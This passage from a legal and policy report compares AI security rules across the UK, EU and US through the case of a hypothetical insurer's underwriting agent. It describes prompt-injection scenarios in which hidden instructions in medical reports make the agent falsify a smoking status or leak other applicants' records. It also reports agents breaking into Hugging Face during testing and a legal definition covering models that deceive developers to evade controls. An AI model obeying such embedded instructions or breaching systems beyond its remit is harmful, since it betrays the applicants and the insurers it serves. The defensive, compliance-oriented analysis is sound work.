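- run a programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the one that protects their most valuable trade secrets.

Other actions cover weaknesses that matter more to the insurer. Developers should look for vulnerabilities after release, for example by paying outsiders who find them, and should share information about attempts to bypass safeguards. The action on data suggests testing and fine-tuning so that systems do not reveal confidential information.

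The G7 governments described all this as voluntary guidance and expected countries to implement it in different ways. In places they wrote that organisations "commit" to something, which is odd because governments wrote the text and companies could decide later whether to endorse it.

They also promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, which launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they carry out the actions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. One of the questionnaire's seven parts covers risk management and information security. About 20 organisations took part in the first round that spring, including several of the large American developers.

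The OECD publishes companies' answers without auditing them, so they show only what companies say they do. A laboratory can write that it limits access to its weights, but readers cannot tell whether that means 12 people or 1,200. A laboratory can also decline to take part. The answers are still of some use to the insurer, which can compare different developers' replies to the same questions. It can also compare the laboratory's replies with the framework that the laboratory has to publish in California, and ask its supplier about any discrepancies.

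### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The first 16 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. No AI security law in the UK, the US or the EU was written for companies from such a mix of countries.

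AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has two items on security. The companies affirmed that they would invest in cyber security and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also pledged to explain how they would keep severe risks within limits they had set, using measures such as "robust security controls" for unreleased weights. Each company was to publish this explanation in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

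The companies set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, could change their approach if they published their reasons, and could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The commitments do not mention data poisoning or prompt injection, and do not name anyone to enforce them.

The Seoul pledge seems to have changed what some companies did. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, and the pledge's deadline is the obvious explanation for the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge can't explain theirs. Other signatories missed the deadline and suffered no penalty.

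SB 53 now partly makes up for the Seoul pledge's lack of legal force by requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California enforces the statute, not the pledge, so a signatory that is too small for SB 53 or has no connection with the state is still bound only by its own promise and by general laws against misleading people.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company agreed to:

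1. monitor its models during training and deployment;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
4. put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements. He said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

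The accord's cyber security commitment protects other people's systems from AI models rather than securing the models themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies will monitor their models' capabilities in areas like cyber security and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord's four layers do not mention stolen weights or poisoned data, so a laboratory could have all four in place and still store its weights carelessly. The commitment covers prompt injection only indirectly, because an injected instruction is one way to make a model break into a system.

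The audit also lacks rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that auditors need rules, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't. He has an obvious interest in this, but he is right about the incentive, because a laboratory that chooses both the auditor and the test can choose easy ones.

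The signatories have since agreed to some dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the results:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls.
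- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of these dates had passed by early December. An auditor hired at the end of that month may have to wait another month for the standards it needs to begin checking. The dates do make compliance with the accord easier to test. If a company announced in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the false statement as deceptive. Missing the deadline would be much harder to punish, because a broken promise is not usually deceptive if the company meant to keep it.

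The accord could lead to legislation. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, and Crowell & Moring note that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the same principles. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, so the agency best placed to act on a false claim of compliance is also helping to shape federal policy.

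The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A statute requiring the same controls would reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves.

The accord is a pledge, and the insurer owes nothing under it because it has not signed. This is true even though the text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", which could be read to include a business that merely uses one.

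### International standards and certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC write voluntary technical standards. Suppliers are likely to mention two of these standards in their sales material.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. An outside body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years with yearly checks. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model, and only the activities that the organisation chose to include. The software firm could therefore hold a valid certificate for its development office even if no one had audited the team that maintains the insurer's chatbot. The insurer should read the scope before it relies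 on the certificate. It might also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security management, because 42001 deals with AI risks of every kind, not just security.

ISO/IEC (2026) published the second standard, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It describes threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. Because the standard aims to provide information, a company can use it as a checklist but would have little to be certified against, so a supplier's claim of "27090 certification" would be questionable.

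Certification is voluntary unless someone with bargaining power or legal authority requires it. If the insurer makes a 42001 certificate a condition of its contract, the software firm breaches the contract by letting the certificate lapse. A law can also reward the use of a standard without requiring it. Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they discover a violation through their own review and substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. A company would probably argue that 42001 qualifies. In the EU, neither standard currently gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

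### What the law has borrowed

Supporters of non-binding texts often argue that they give countries a shared vocabulary that lawmakers can use. One example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which was revised in November 2023 to describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The same words are in Article 2 of the Convention and Article 3 of the EU AI Act. The overlap is probably deliberate, since according to a recital to the Act, the EU wanted its definition to align closely with the work of international organisations.

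The claim therefore holds for at least one binding law. The insurer can draw up one list of its AI systems and use it in several countries, leaving out a spreadsheet that only applies fixed rules. But the definition only determines what the law covers and imposes no security duties.

Lawmakers have also borrowed wording on security, with less effect. Recital 115 to the AI Act follows the G7's sixth action almost word for word in its list of what to secure, but the recital is not binding. The phrase "unreleased model weights" appeared in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in July 2023, then in the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, and since 2025 in California's SB 53. The state's legislators may simply have used the industry's normal term, and they put it in a disclosure duty that sets no level of protection.

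Wording has also moved in the other direction. Under the G7 code, a developer's cyber security should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The European Commission had used nearly the same phrase in April 2021, in its first draft of what became Article 15 of the AI Act.

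## What the differences mean for a company deploying AI in several countries

The motor insurer's chatbot falls outside the EU's high-risk rules. Suppose the insurer, part of a group with a yearly turnover of €5 billion, moves into life insurance. It buys access to the American laboratory's general-purpose model and builds an AI agent on it without the software firm's help. The agent reads application forms and medical reports, asks applicants follow-up questions and sets a premium. The group uses the agent in the UK, Germany and New York.

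The group's London company builds the agent and runs it on rented cloud servers. A subsidiary in Dublin sells the policies in Germany under an Irish authorisation that lets it sell across the EU. A third company holds a New York insurance licence. If an applicant's medical report contains a hidden line telling the agent to record a heavy smoker as a non-smoker, the trick could work in all three markets. But the duties to prevent it differ between markets and fall on different companies.

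### What connects a company to each set of rules

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a company depends partly on where the company does business and partly on where its system's output is used. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act that predates the final amendments, shows the main criteria for who is covered in Article 2. The Act applies to deployers in the EU and to providers that put a system on the EU market or into service there, wherever those providers are based. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union".

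The Dublin subsidiary is a deployer in the EU. The London company is covered because it supplies the agent to Dublin for first use, which counts as putting it into service, and because the premiums it calculates are used in Germany. Moving the servers to London or Ohio would change neither fact.

Nationality is irrelevant under the output rule, so a German citizen who applies for cover while living in Brooklyn doesn't bring the New York company under the Act. But if the company sends the agent's individual risk scores to a reinsurer in Munich, which uses them to set its own terms, then on a literal reading the output is used in the EU. A recital to the Act refers to output "intended" for use there, which might protect a company whose results reached Munich without its knowledge, but this company sent them deliberately. Sending the reinsurer totals instead of individual scores would be safer.

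The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The London company therefore has no duties under the Act when it attacks its own prototype with invented applications, but it would lose that exemption if it ran a trial on real German applicants.

Data protection law uses a different test. Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the processing happens. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The UK GDPR has the same structure, so it protects some people in the US. When the London company scores New York applicants on behalf of its sister company, it owes the UK security duty for their medical records too, because it is processing them from a UK establishment.

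Financial rules mostly apply to authorised companies, so DORA binds the Dublin insurer, Part 500 binds the New York insurer and the UK regulators' rules bind the London insurer. The laboratory has none of these authorisations, so it has no direct duties under those rules, even though all three insurers depend on its model.

Contracts aren't tied to one country, so the London company and the laboratory could agree in theirs to apply an American guideline to a system used only in Germany.

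### Which rules apply to whom

| Rules | What brings a company in | The insurer's group | Its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code, EN 304 223, NIST profile | A contract that adopts them | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Supply, use or output in the EU | London as provider and Dublin as deployer, from December 2027 | The laboratory, for the written agreement with the provider |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Supplying a model with systemic risk in the EU | No | The laboratory, if its model is in that class |
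| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a digital product in the EU | Probably not for an in-house agent | Only for products they sell |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Establishment, or dealing with people there | All three companies, for at least some of their data | Yes, if they process applicants' data |
| DORA | Authorisation as an EU financial company | Dublin | Mostly through contracts |
| UK financial rules | UK authorisation | London | Mostly through contracts |
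| New York Part 500 | State licence | New York | Through contracts |
| UK NIS Regulations and NIS2 | Providing a covered service | No | The cloud company |
| US frontier laws | Computing power and, for the main duties, revenue | No | The laboratory, if it is large enough |
| US government contract terms | A government contract or subcontract | No | Only for that work |
| Treaties and pledges | Ratification or signature | No | The laboratory, for pledges it signed |

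Most of these laws bind a particular company rather than the corporate group it belongs to. If a New York subsidiary neglects its yearly tests, that subsidiary breaches Part 500, even if all the group's security engineers work in London. The group needs to record which of its companies owes each duty before it decides who will do the work.

DORA also creates duties within the group, because it treats a parent or sister company that runs technology for an EU insurer as a technology supplier. The Dublin company therefore needs a formal contract with its sister company in London. It probably also needs a plan for ending that arrangement, since the agent decides whom the Dublin company insures and at what price.

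HIPAA is not in the table because it covers neither life insurers nor motor insurers. The New York company's duties to secure applicants' medical histories come from insurance regulation and state law.

### When the insurer becomes a provider

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the London company is the provider because it built the agent and put it into service in its own group. It would still be the provider if it had hired the software firm to write the code, and it makes no difference that it doesn't charge for the agent. If the insurer had bought a finished underwriting system, the supplier would be the provider and the insurer would only be a deployer, with fewer duties.

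Article 25 adds ways for a company to become the provider of a system that it didn't build:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as pricing life cover.

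Putting a logo on somebody else's system is the riskiest of these in practice, because it is quick to do and can leave the insurer responsible for the security of a model whose training data it has never seen. The insurer should settle who has access to the technical documents before it rebrands the system.

ETSI's table of roles states that system operators can become providers "if they make changes to the system". That is too broad for the AI Act, which requires a substantial modification, meaning one that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt wouldn't qualify. The London company therefore has a reason to cover yearly updates of the mortality data in its first assessment, because those updates would then not be substantial modifications.

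Once it is a provider, the London company has to meet Article 15 itself and write the instructions it would otherwise have received from another provider. It must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess the agent's conformity, sign a declaration, register the agent and monitor it in use. Because it is outside the EU, it needs an authorised representative there. The Dublin company could take on that role and remain a deployer.

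Building the agent doesn't normally make the insurer the provider of the underlying model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on life insurance records would use far less.

Under the same guidelines, a company that builds a model into a system and puts that system on the EU market counts as the model's provider if the laboratory has clearly excluded the model from that market. The insurer could then owe duties for a model whose weights it can't inspect. If the laboratory's licence terms say "not for use in the EU", the project should stop until the lawyers have dealt with the restriction.

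### One baseline, three builds or a common core

A company can't always apply the strictest duty on each subject everywhere, because duties can't always be ranked by strictness. Where they can, this is the simplest plan, since engineers learn one set of rules and the company is ready if other countries tighten theirs. Record-keeping shows the difficulty. New York requires its licensees to keep audit trails of security events for at least three years, and records that could reconstruct important financial transactions for at least five. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for a high-risk system's logs. But the GDPR doesn't let a company keep personal data longer than it needs to, so it would be hard to defend keeping every German applicant's medical answers for five years because New York requires that for some financial records.

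The group could instead build three separate agents. An attacker who compromised the New York agent would not then have access to the German one, and each regulator would have a smaller system to examine. Some separation is unavoidable anyway, because EU and UK equality rules prevent insurers from charging men and women different premiums, while life insurers in New York can price by sex. But each agent would need its own test programme, even though most of the vulnerabilities would be the same. Engineers would be likely to fix a vulnerability in the British agent and discover months later that nobody had fixed it in the German one.

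A common core with local additions seems the best choice for this insurer. The core would contain the laboratory's model, the software that reads medical reports, the limits on the agent's permissions, the main tests and the logging system. For each country, the insurer would add local pricing rules, retention periods, language tests and paperwork. The language tests matter for security because an English test set may miss a hidden instruction in German.

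However, sharing a core can bring extra legal duties. Under Part 500, larger "Class A" companies must meet additional requirements, including independent audits and centralised logging. The New York company is in that class if it has at least $20 million in yearly revenue and if it and its affiliates together have either more than $1 billion in yearly revenue or more than 2,000 employees. Affiliates count towards those group totals only if they share systems or security resources with it. The New York company might therefore avoid the class if the group keeps three separate agents and security teams. It very probably enters the class if it joins the €5 billion group's common core, provided its own revenue meets the $20 million threshold.

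The New York company may adopt its London affiliate's security programme as its own, which saves work, but the state regulator can then ask for the relevant London documents. The London team needs to know this when it writes them, because the company may have to explain to the regulator why an internal note called a control "good enough for now".

### Four controls in the common core

The core needs a checklist, and NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues, is a reasonable candidate because it mentions insurers that use AI to determine risk and premiums. It covers 106 outcomes and gives each a proposed priority of 1, 2 or 3 for securing AI systems. A 3, the lowest priority, still means "foundational". The table compares four of the insurer's controls with that draft, the European standard and the AI Act.

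| Control | EN 304 223 | NIST draft profile | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | 5.2.1-1: list all assets and how they connect | ID.AM-02 and ID.AM-07: list software, services and data | Nothing in Article 15. Article 11 requires technical documentation |
| Adversarial testing | 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2: test before release and before deployment | ID.RA-01: find, validate and record vulnerabilities, including adversarial input | Article 15(5): the system must be resilient to attack |
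| Supplier assurance | 5.1.2-4 and 5.1.2-7: assess outside components and providers | GV.SC-05 to GV.SC-07: contract terms, checks before signing, monitoring afterwards | Article 15(5) covers poisoned ready-made components. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement |
| Logging | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | PR.PS-04: produce log records for monitoring | Nothing in Article 15. Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover logs |

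A row in a table comparing these texts shows only that they deal with the same subject. A company following EN 304 223 mostly has to show that it carried out an activity. A company using the NIST draft compares its current results with targets it chose. Under Article 15, the provider has to show that a particular system has an appropriate level of security, and an authority can disagree.

The inventory is the easiest control to share. One database can list the laboratory's model and its version, the system prompt, the fine-tuning data, the access keys and every system the agent can reach. New York requires further details, such as each asset's owner, location, sensitivity and end-of-support date, but these only add columns to the same database. NIST gives data inventories its highest priority and suggests recording where data came from and how the company transformed it for training. The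 insurer can do this for its own records but not for the laboratory's training data, so there the database will refer to whatever the laboratory has disclosed.

An inventory also isn't technical documentation under the AI Act. It describes everything the group has today, while the documentation describes one system in enough detail for an authority to assess it. Both can become wrong if the laboratory changes its hosted model overnight. ETSI's standard recommends that developers offer versioned interfaces and early access to new models, and the insurer would do well to ask for both in its contract.

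The differences in what a company must prove are clearest for testing, where the same report supports a different conclusion under each framework. Suppose independent testers put hidden instructions in 500 invented medical reports, and the agent obeys nine of them. The company has evidence that it tested the agent, as EN 304 223 requires, although the standard also requires a design that withstands attacks. For the NIST profile, the company records the weakness and decides how urgently to fix it. Under Article 15, it has to argue that a 1.8% failure rate is appropriate for a system that decides whether people can get life cover, or add protection, such as a person who checks each medical report that changes the premium.

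New York requires a penetration test, a simulated break-in, at least once a year, and DORA requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. One exercise could satisfy both if it covered the companies and systems that each rule applies to. Testers will also need to update their list of attacks. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks against AI agents, with comments open until 18 December 2026. A test plan based on the older taxonomy may not adequately cover what an agent can do with its tools.

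The texts differ in how far they accept an explanation for gaps in a supplier's documentation. The European standard accepts a written justification for using a poorly documented component, but that justification is not a defence under Article 15 if the component contains a backdoor. NIST suggests making sure that a supplier's training methods and input data are "accessible and transparent", which a large laboratory is unlikely to allow in full.

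UK financial supervisors look closely at how far a firm can rely on a supplier's assurance. A&O Shearman recalls a case in which a senior manager had accepted a supplier's assurances, although some of them only described what the supplier intended to do. The Prudential Regulation Authority decided that this fell short of reasonable steps. A letter saying that the laboratory "will have" stronger controls by summer might go in the supplier file for EN 304 223, but the manager who signs off the London agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that the controls exist.

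Logging looks simple but may be the hardest control to share across countries, because the purposes of the logs differ. Under the European standard, the operator logs user actions for security and investigations. Under the AI Act, logs also help to identify when a system has become risky and to monitor it after release. A company can record one stream of events for all countries and label each entry by purpose. It would then keep each entry for the period set by each country's rules and remove medical details that investigators wouldn't need.

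The insurer can see that the agent changed an applicant's smoking status but may not see why, because some of the necessary records will be on the laboratory's servers. People at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI, so the insurer can't yet rely on that guidance to decide which records to request from the laboratory.

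The mapping should be dated because the NIST profile is a draft and may change. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and although NIST planned a fuller draft for that year, none seems to have appeared by early December. NIST reports that participants in its January workshop raised the issue of the profile's stability over time. If a compliance team copies the draft's outcome codes into hundreds of supplier contracts and the codes then change, it may have to amend all of them.

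### Passing duties on to the laboratory

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to meet and pass on duties that its customer owes. The Dublin company could require London to grant it inspection rights, and London could require the same of the laboratory. The clauses should describe actions that the supplier controls. "The supplier shall comply with Article 15" is a poor clause for a model developer, because Article 15 applies to the finished agent. It would be better to require the laboratory to give 30 days' notice of a model change, keep the old version available during that time, and disclose relevant security test results. The insurer can take further details from voluntary texts if the contract turns their recommendations into obligations.

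The laboratory may simply refuse. A €5 billion insurer is a big customer for a software firm with 40 employees, but perhaps one of thousands for a large AI developer that offers everybody the same terms. The insurer has several ways to respond:

- Use the law as leverage. Both Article 25(4) and DORA call for written terms. The laboratory can reject the insurer's preferred wording, but if it rejects the terms that DORA requires, the Dublin company can't lawfully use it for a critical function.
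- Buy through the cloud company. It probably has standard terms for banks and insurers already, although these may cover its servers and not the laboratory's model.
- Accept other evidence. DORA's technical rules allow pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection, and outside certificates in some circumstances. An insurer that supervises an important supplier can't rely only on certificates indefinitely.
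- Reduce its dependence. The insurer could prevent the agent from issuing a policy without a separate check, or keep a second model ready.
- Run an open-weight model itself. It would no longer need the laboratory's cooperation for every update, but it would have to secure the weights and test the replacement.

The Dublin insurer would still have its own duties even if it won every contract clause it asked for. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the UK regulators' draft guidance, firms should test whether their recovery plans work when a supplier is compromised or unavailable. Even with a right to compensation from the laboratory, the insurer would need human underwriters or a simpler pricing system to keep pricing applications after the model fails.

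Commercial pressure may ease the bargaining problem for DORA, because thousands of financial companies need similar clauses and a laboratory that wants to sell to banks and insurers must eventually offer acceptable terms. It is less likely to help with unusual requests. If only this insurer wants the laboratory's records of how the model handled German medical reports, the laboratory has little reason to build a service for it.

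### What compliance costs

Good figures on the cost of securing AI under several countries' laws are hard to find. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels research institute the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated the cost of meeting the requirements then planned for the AI Act. For a hypothetical system that cost €170,000 to develop, the estimate was €29,277 a year, including €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. Setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

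Even the highest of these figures is less than 0.01% of the insurer's turnover. But the study modelled hours and wages before the law existed, and didn't measure what companies later spent. It also covered only one legal system, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company saves by using the same controls across three.

A 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office helps explain why duplication persists. It compared the security requirements that four federal agencies set for states using their data. Depending on the agency, between 49% and 79% of the requirements had details that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed logins should lock an account, even though all four agencies had drawn on NIST's guidance. The study covered ordinary data security in American states, but the London team would recognise the problem of organisations agreeing on a control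 and still setting different numbers for it.

### Should countries recognise each other's checks?

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's assessments as if their own assessment bodies had carried them out. The insurer could then test the agent once and use the result in London, Dublin and New York. The case for this is strong where the attacks are the same, because few people can test AI agents properly, and repeating a test to fill in a different form takes them away from finding new weaknesses. Small suppliers would benefit more than the insurer because fixed costs are harder for them to absorb.

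Ordinary cyber security has precedents for countries recognising each other's security checks. More than 30 countries, including the UK, Germany and the US, belong to an arrangement for recognising security certificates for IT products. Singapore and Germany recognise each other's security labels for some consumer devices. The larger arrangement mostly limits recognition to the lower levels of assurance, so governments seem less willing to trust foreign laboratories with difficult checks than with routine ones.

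Recognising another country's assessment is harder for AI security because countries don't yet check the same thing. The UK has no statutory equivalent of Article 15 of the EU AI Act and no official certificate that the EU could accept. New York's yearly statement covers a company's security programme, while an EU declaration covers an AI system. Companies might also choose the most lenient assessor, and an agent's certificate might mean little after the laboratory replaced its model.

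An agreement between assessment bodies wouldn't help this insurer much. The insurer can do its own assessment of the life agent under the AI Act, so it has no outside assessment for another country to recognise. It would gain more if the regulators agreed on a common format for test evidence that covers the attacks tried, the failures, the model version and the date. Each regulator could still decide whether nine failures in 500 were too many.

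## Reporting an AI security incident in several countries

A hidden instruction that works on the insurer's life underwriting agent may work in all three of its markets on the same day. The group's duty to report the attack depends mostly on the harm that follows, because each law defines an incident by a different harm.

### What counts as an incident

Under both versions of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This definition is wide enough to cover hidden text that makes the agent record a heavy smoker as a non-smoker, because the text unlawfully alters personal data. The insurer must keep a record of the breach, but it needn't notify the regulator if the change is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, which may be the case here because the change benefits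 the smoker.

Under the UK's NIS Regulations, an incident is currently reportable if it has a significant impact on the continuity of an essential or digital service (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Stealing a copy of a grid operator's forecasting model would therefore not be reportable if everything kept working. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would lower this threshold to cover incidents likely to have a significant effect, such as attackers getting into a system and waiting (UK government, *Incident reporting*, 2025). NIS2 also covers incidents involving severe financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others.

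DORA covers harm to data as well as to services, but it requires reports only of "major" incidents. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two other thresholds, such as those for the number of clients affected, duration and cost.

The Cyber Resilience Act is about weaknesses in products. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a vulnerability is "actively exploited" once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions. A manufacturer may therefore have to report before anyone has lost anything, although a speculative risk isn't enough.

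The AI Act sets a higher threshold for reporting. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious cyber security breaches, including the theft of model weights.

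Even fewer events count as a "critical safety incident" under the American frontier laws. Besides deaths, injuries and catastrophes, the Californian definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

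New York's financial regulator requires a licensed company to report a cyber security incident if the company must also notify another government body, if the incident is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of its operations, or if it involves ransomware in a material part of its systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so listed companies have to report only incidents that are material to investors.

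| Rules | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and EU GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller (a processor tells the controller) | Data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible. People affected: without undue delay |
| UK NIS Regulations | Significant impact on continuity of an essential service, or substantial impact on a digital one | Regulated person | Its regulator | 72 hours after awareness |
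| UK Bill (not yet law) | Also incidents likely to have a significant impact | Regulated person | Its regulator and the NCSC | 24 hours, then full report at 72 hours |
| UK financial rules, from 18 March 2027 | Operational incident above set thresholds | Authorised firm | Financial regulators, through one portal | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | Covered organisation | National response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month later |
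| DORA | Major technology incident | Financial company | Its financial regulator | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness. Update 72 hours later, final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Manufacturer | National response team and the EU cyber security agency, ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours. Final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after the second notice of an incident |
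| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident, plus serious security breaches under the code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days by type, with 5 for a security breach |
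| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services, or the state authorities in New York and Illinois | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The others, from January 2027: 72 hours |
| New York Part 500 | Incident reportable elsewhere, materially harmful, or involving ransomware | Licensed company | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
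| SEC rules | Material cyber security incident | US-listed company | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| US critical infrastructure rule (not in force) | Substantial cyber incident | Larger companies in critical sectors, as proposed | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |

The deadlines are hard to compare directly because they run from different events. The GDPR deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, DORA's four hours from when it classifies the incident, and the SEC's four days from when it decides the incident is material. Foreign companies listed in the US generally follow a different SEC procedure, tied to what they disclose elsewhere.

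The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the sections of the AI Act that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, but apparently not Article 73. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers no systems until the first ones become high-risk on 2 December 2027. The American rule is based on a 2022 statute that left the details to CISA, which proposed them in April 2024 and later postponed the final rule to May 2026. No final rule appears to be in force in early December 2026.

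### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose that on a Monday in December 2026 the laboratory moves its hosted model to a new version that is more likely to follow instructions inside documents. On Tuesday, somebody applies for life cover in Germany and attaches a medical report containing a hidden instruction for the agent to add notes from other recent applications to its follow-up questions. The agent complies. It has access to those notes because the London team let it read every open application, although it needed only one. The insurer and its supplier have therefore each contributed to the leak.

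At **hour 0**, 9 a.m. on Wednesday, an employee in Dublin checking a sample of outgoing messages finds three strangers' diagnoses in one of them.

At hour 3, the London team confirms that the agent sent the message and disconnects the agent. Dublin now knows with reasonable certainty that personal data has leaked, so its 72-hour GDPR deadline for notifying the regulator has started. Because London runs the agent on Dublin's behalf, it must tell Dublin what it learns without undue delay. It must do the same for its New York sister company if it finds New York files in the messages.

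At hour 6, Dublin classifies the incident as major. Lawyers could argue about whether a prompt injection is an "intrusion", but the lost medical data and the effect in more than one EU country probably cross two of the other thresholds. Dublin must send its first notification to the Central Bank of Ireland by hour 10.

London should also call its own financial regulators, which already expect firms to be open with them and to report serious matters promptly. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *PS26/2* (2026) sets a common reporting regime for the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England from 18 March 2027. Burning Cost (2026), a site about insurance pricing, reads the new rules as giving every authorised insurer 24 hours to report an incident once it meets the thresholds.

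**Hour 24.** Dublin has filed one report and still knows very little:

- It doesn't know how many people are affected. The agent sent thousands of free-text messages that week, and searching them for other people's illnesses takes longer than a day.
- The applicant may be the attacker, or a victim whose clinic uses a tampered document template.
- Only the laboratory can properly compare the two versions of its model, and it also holds some of the records.
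- Other customers of the laboratory may have the same problem. If so, the insurer will probably learn about it from the press.

Organisations reporting an incident often depend on suppliers for the facts. Over 40% of incidents reported in 2025 were linked to third-party providers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules*.

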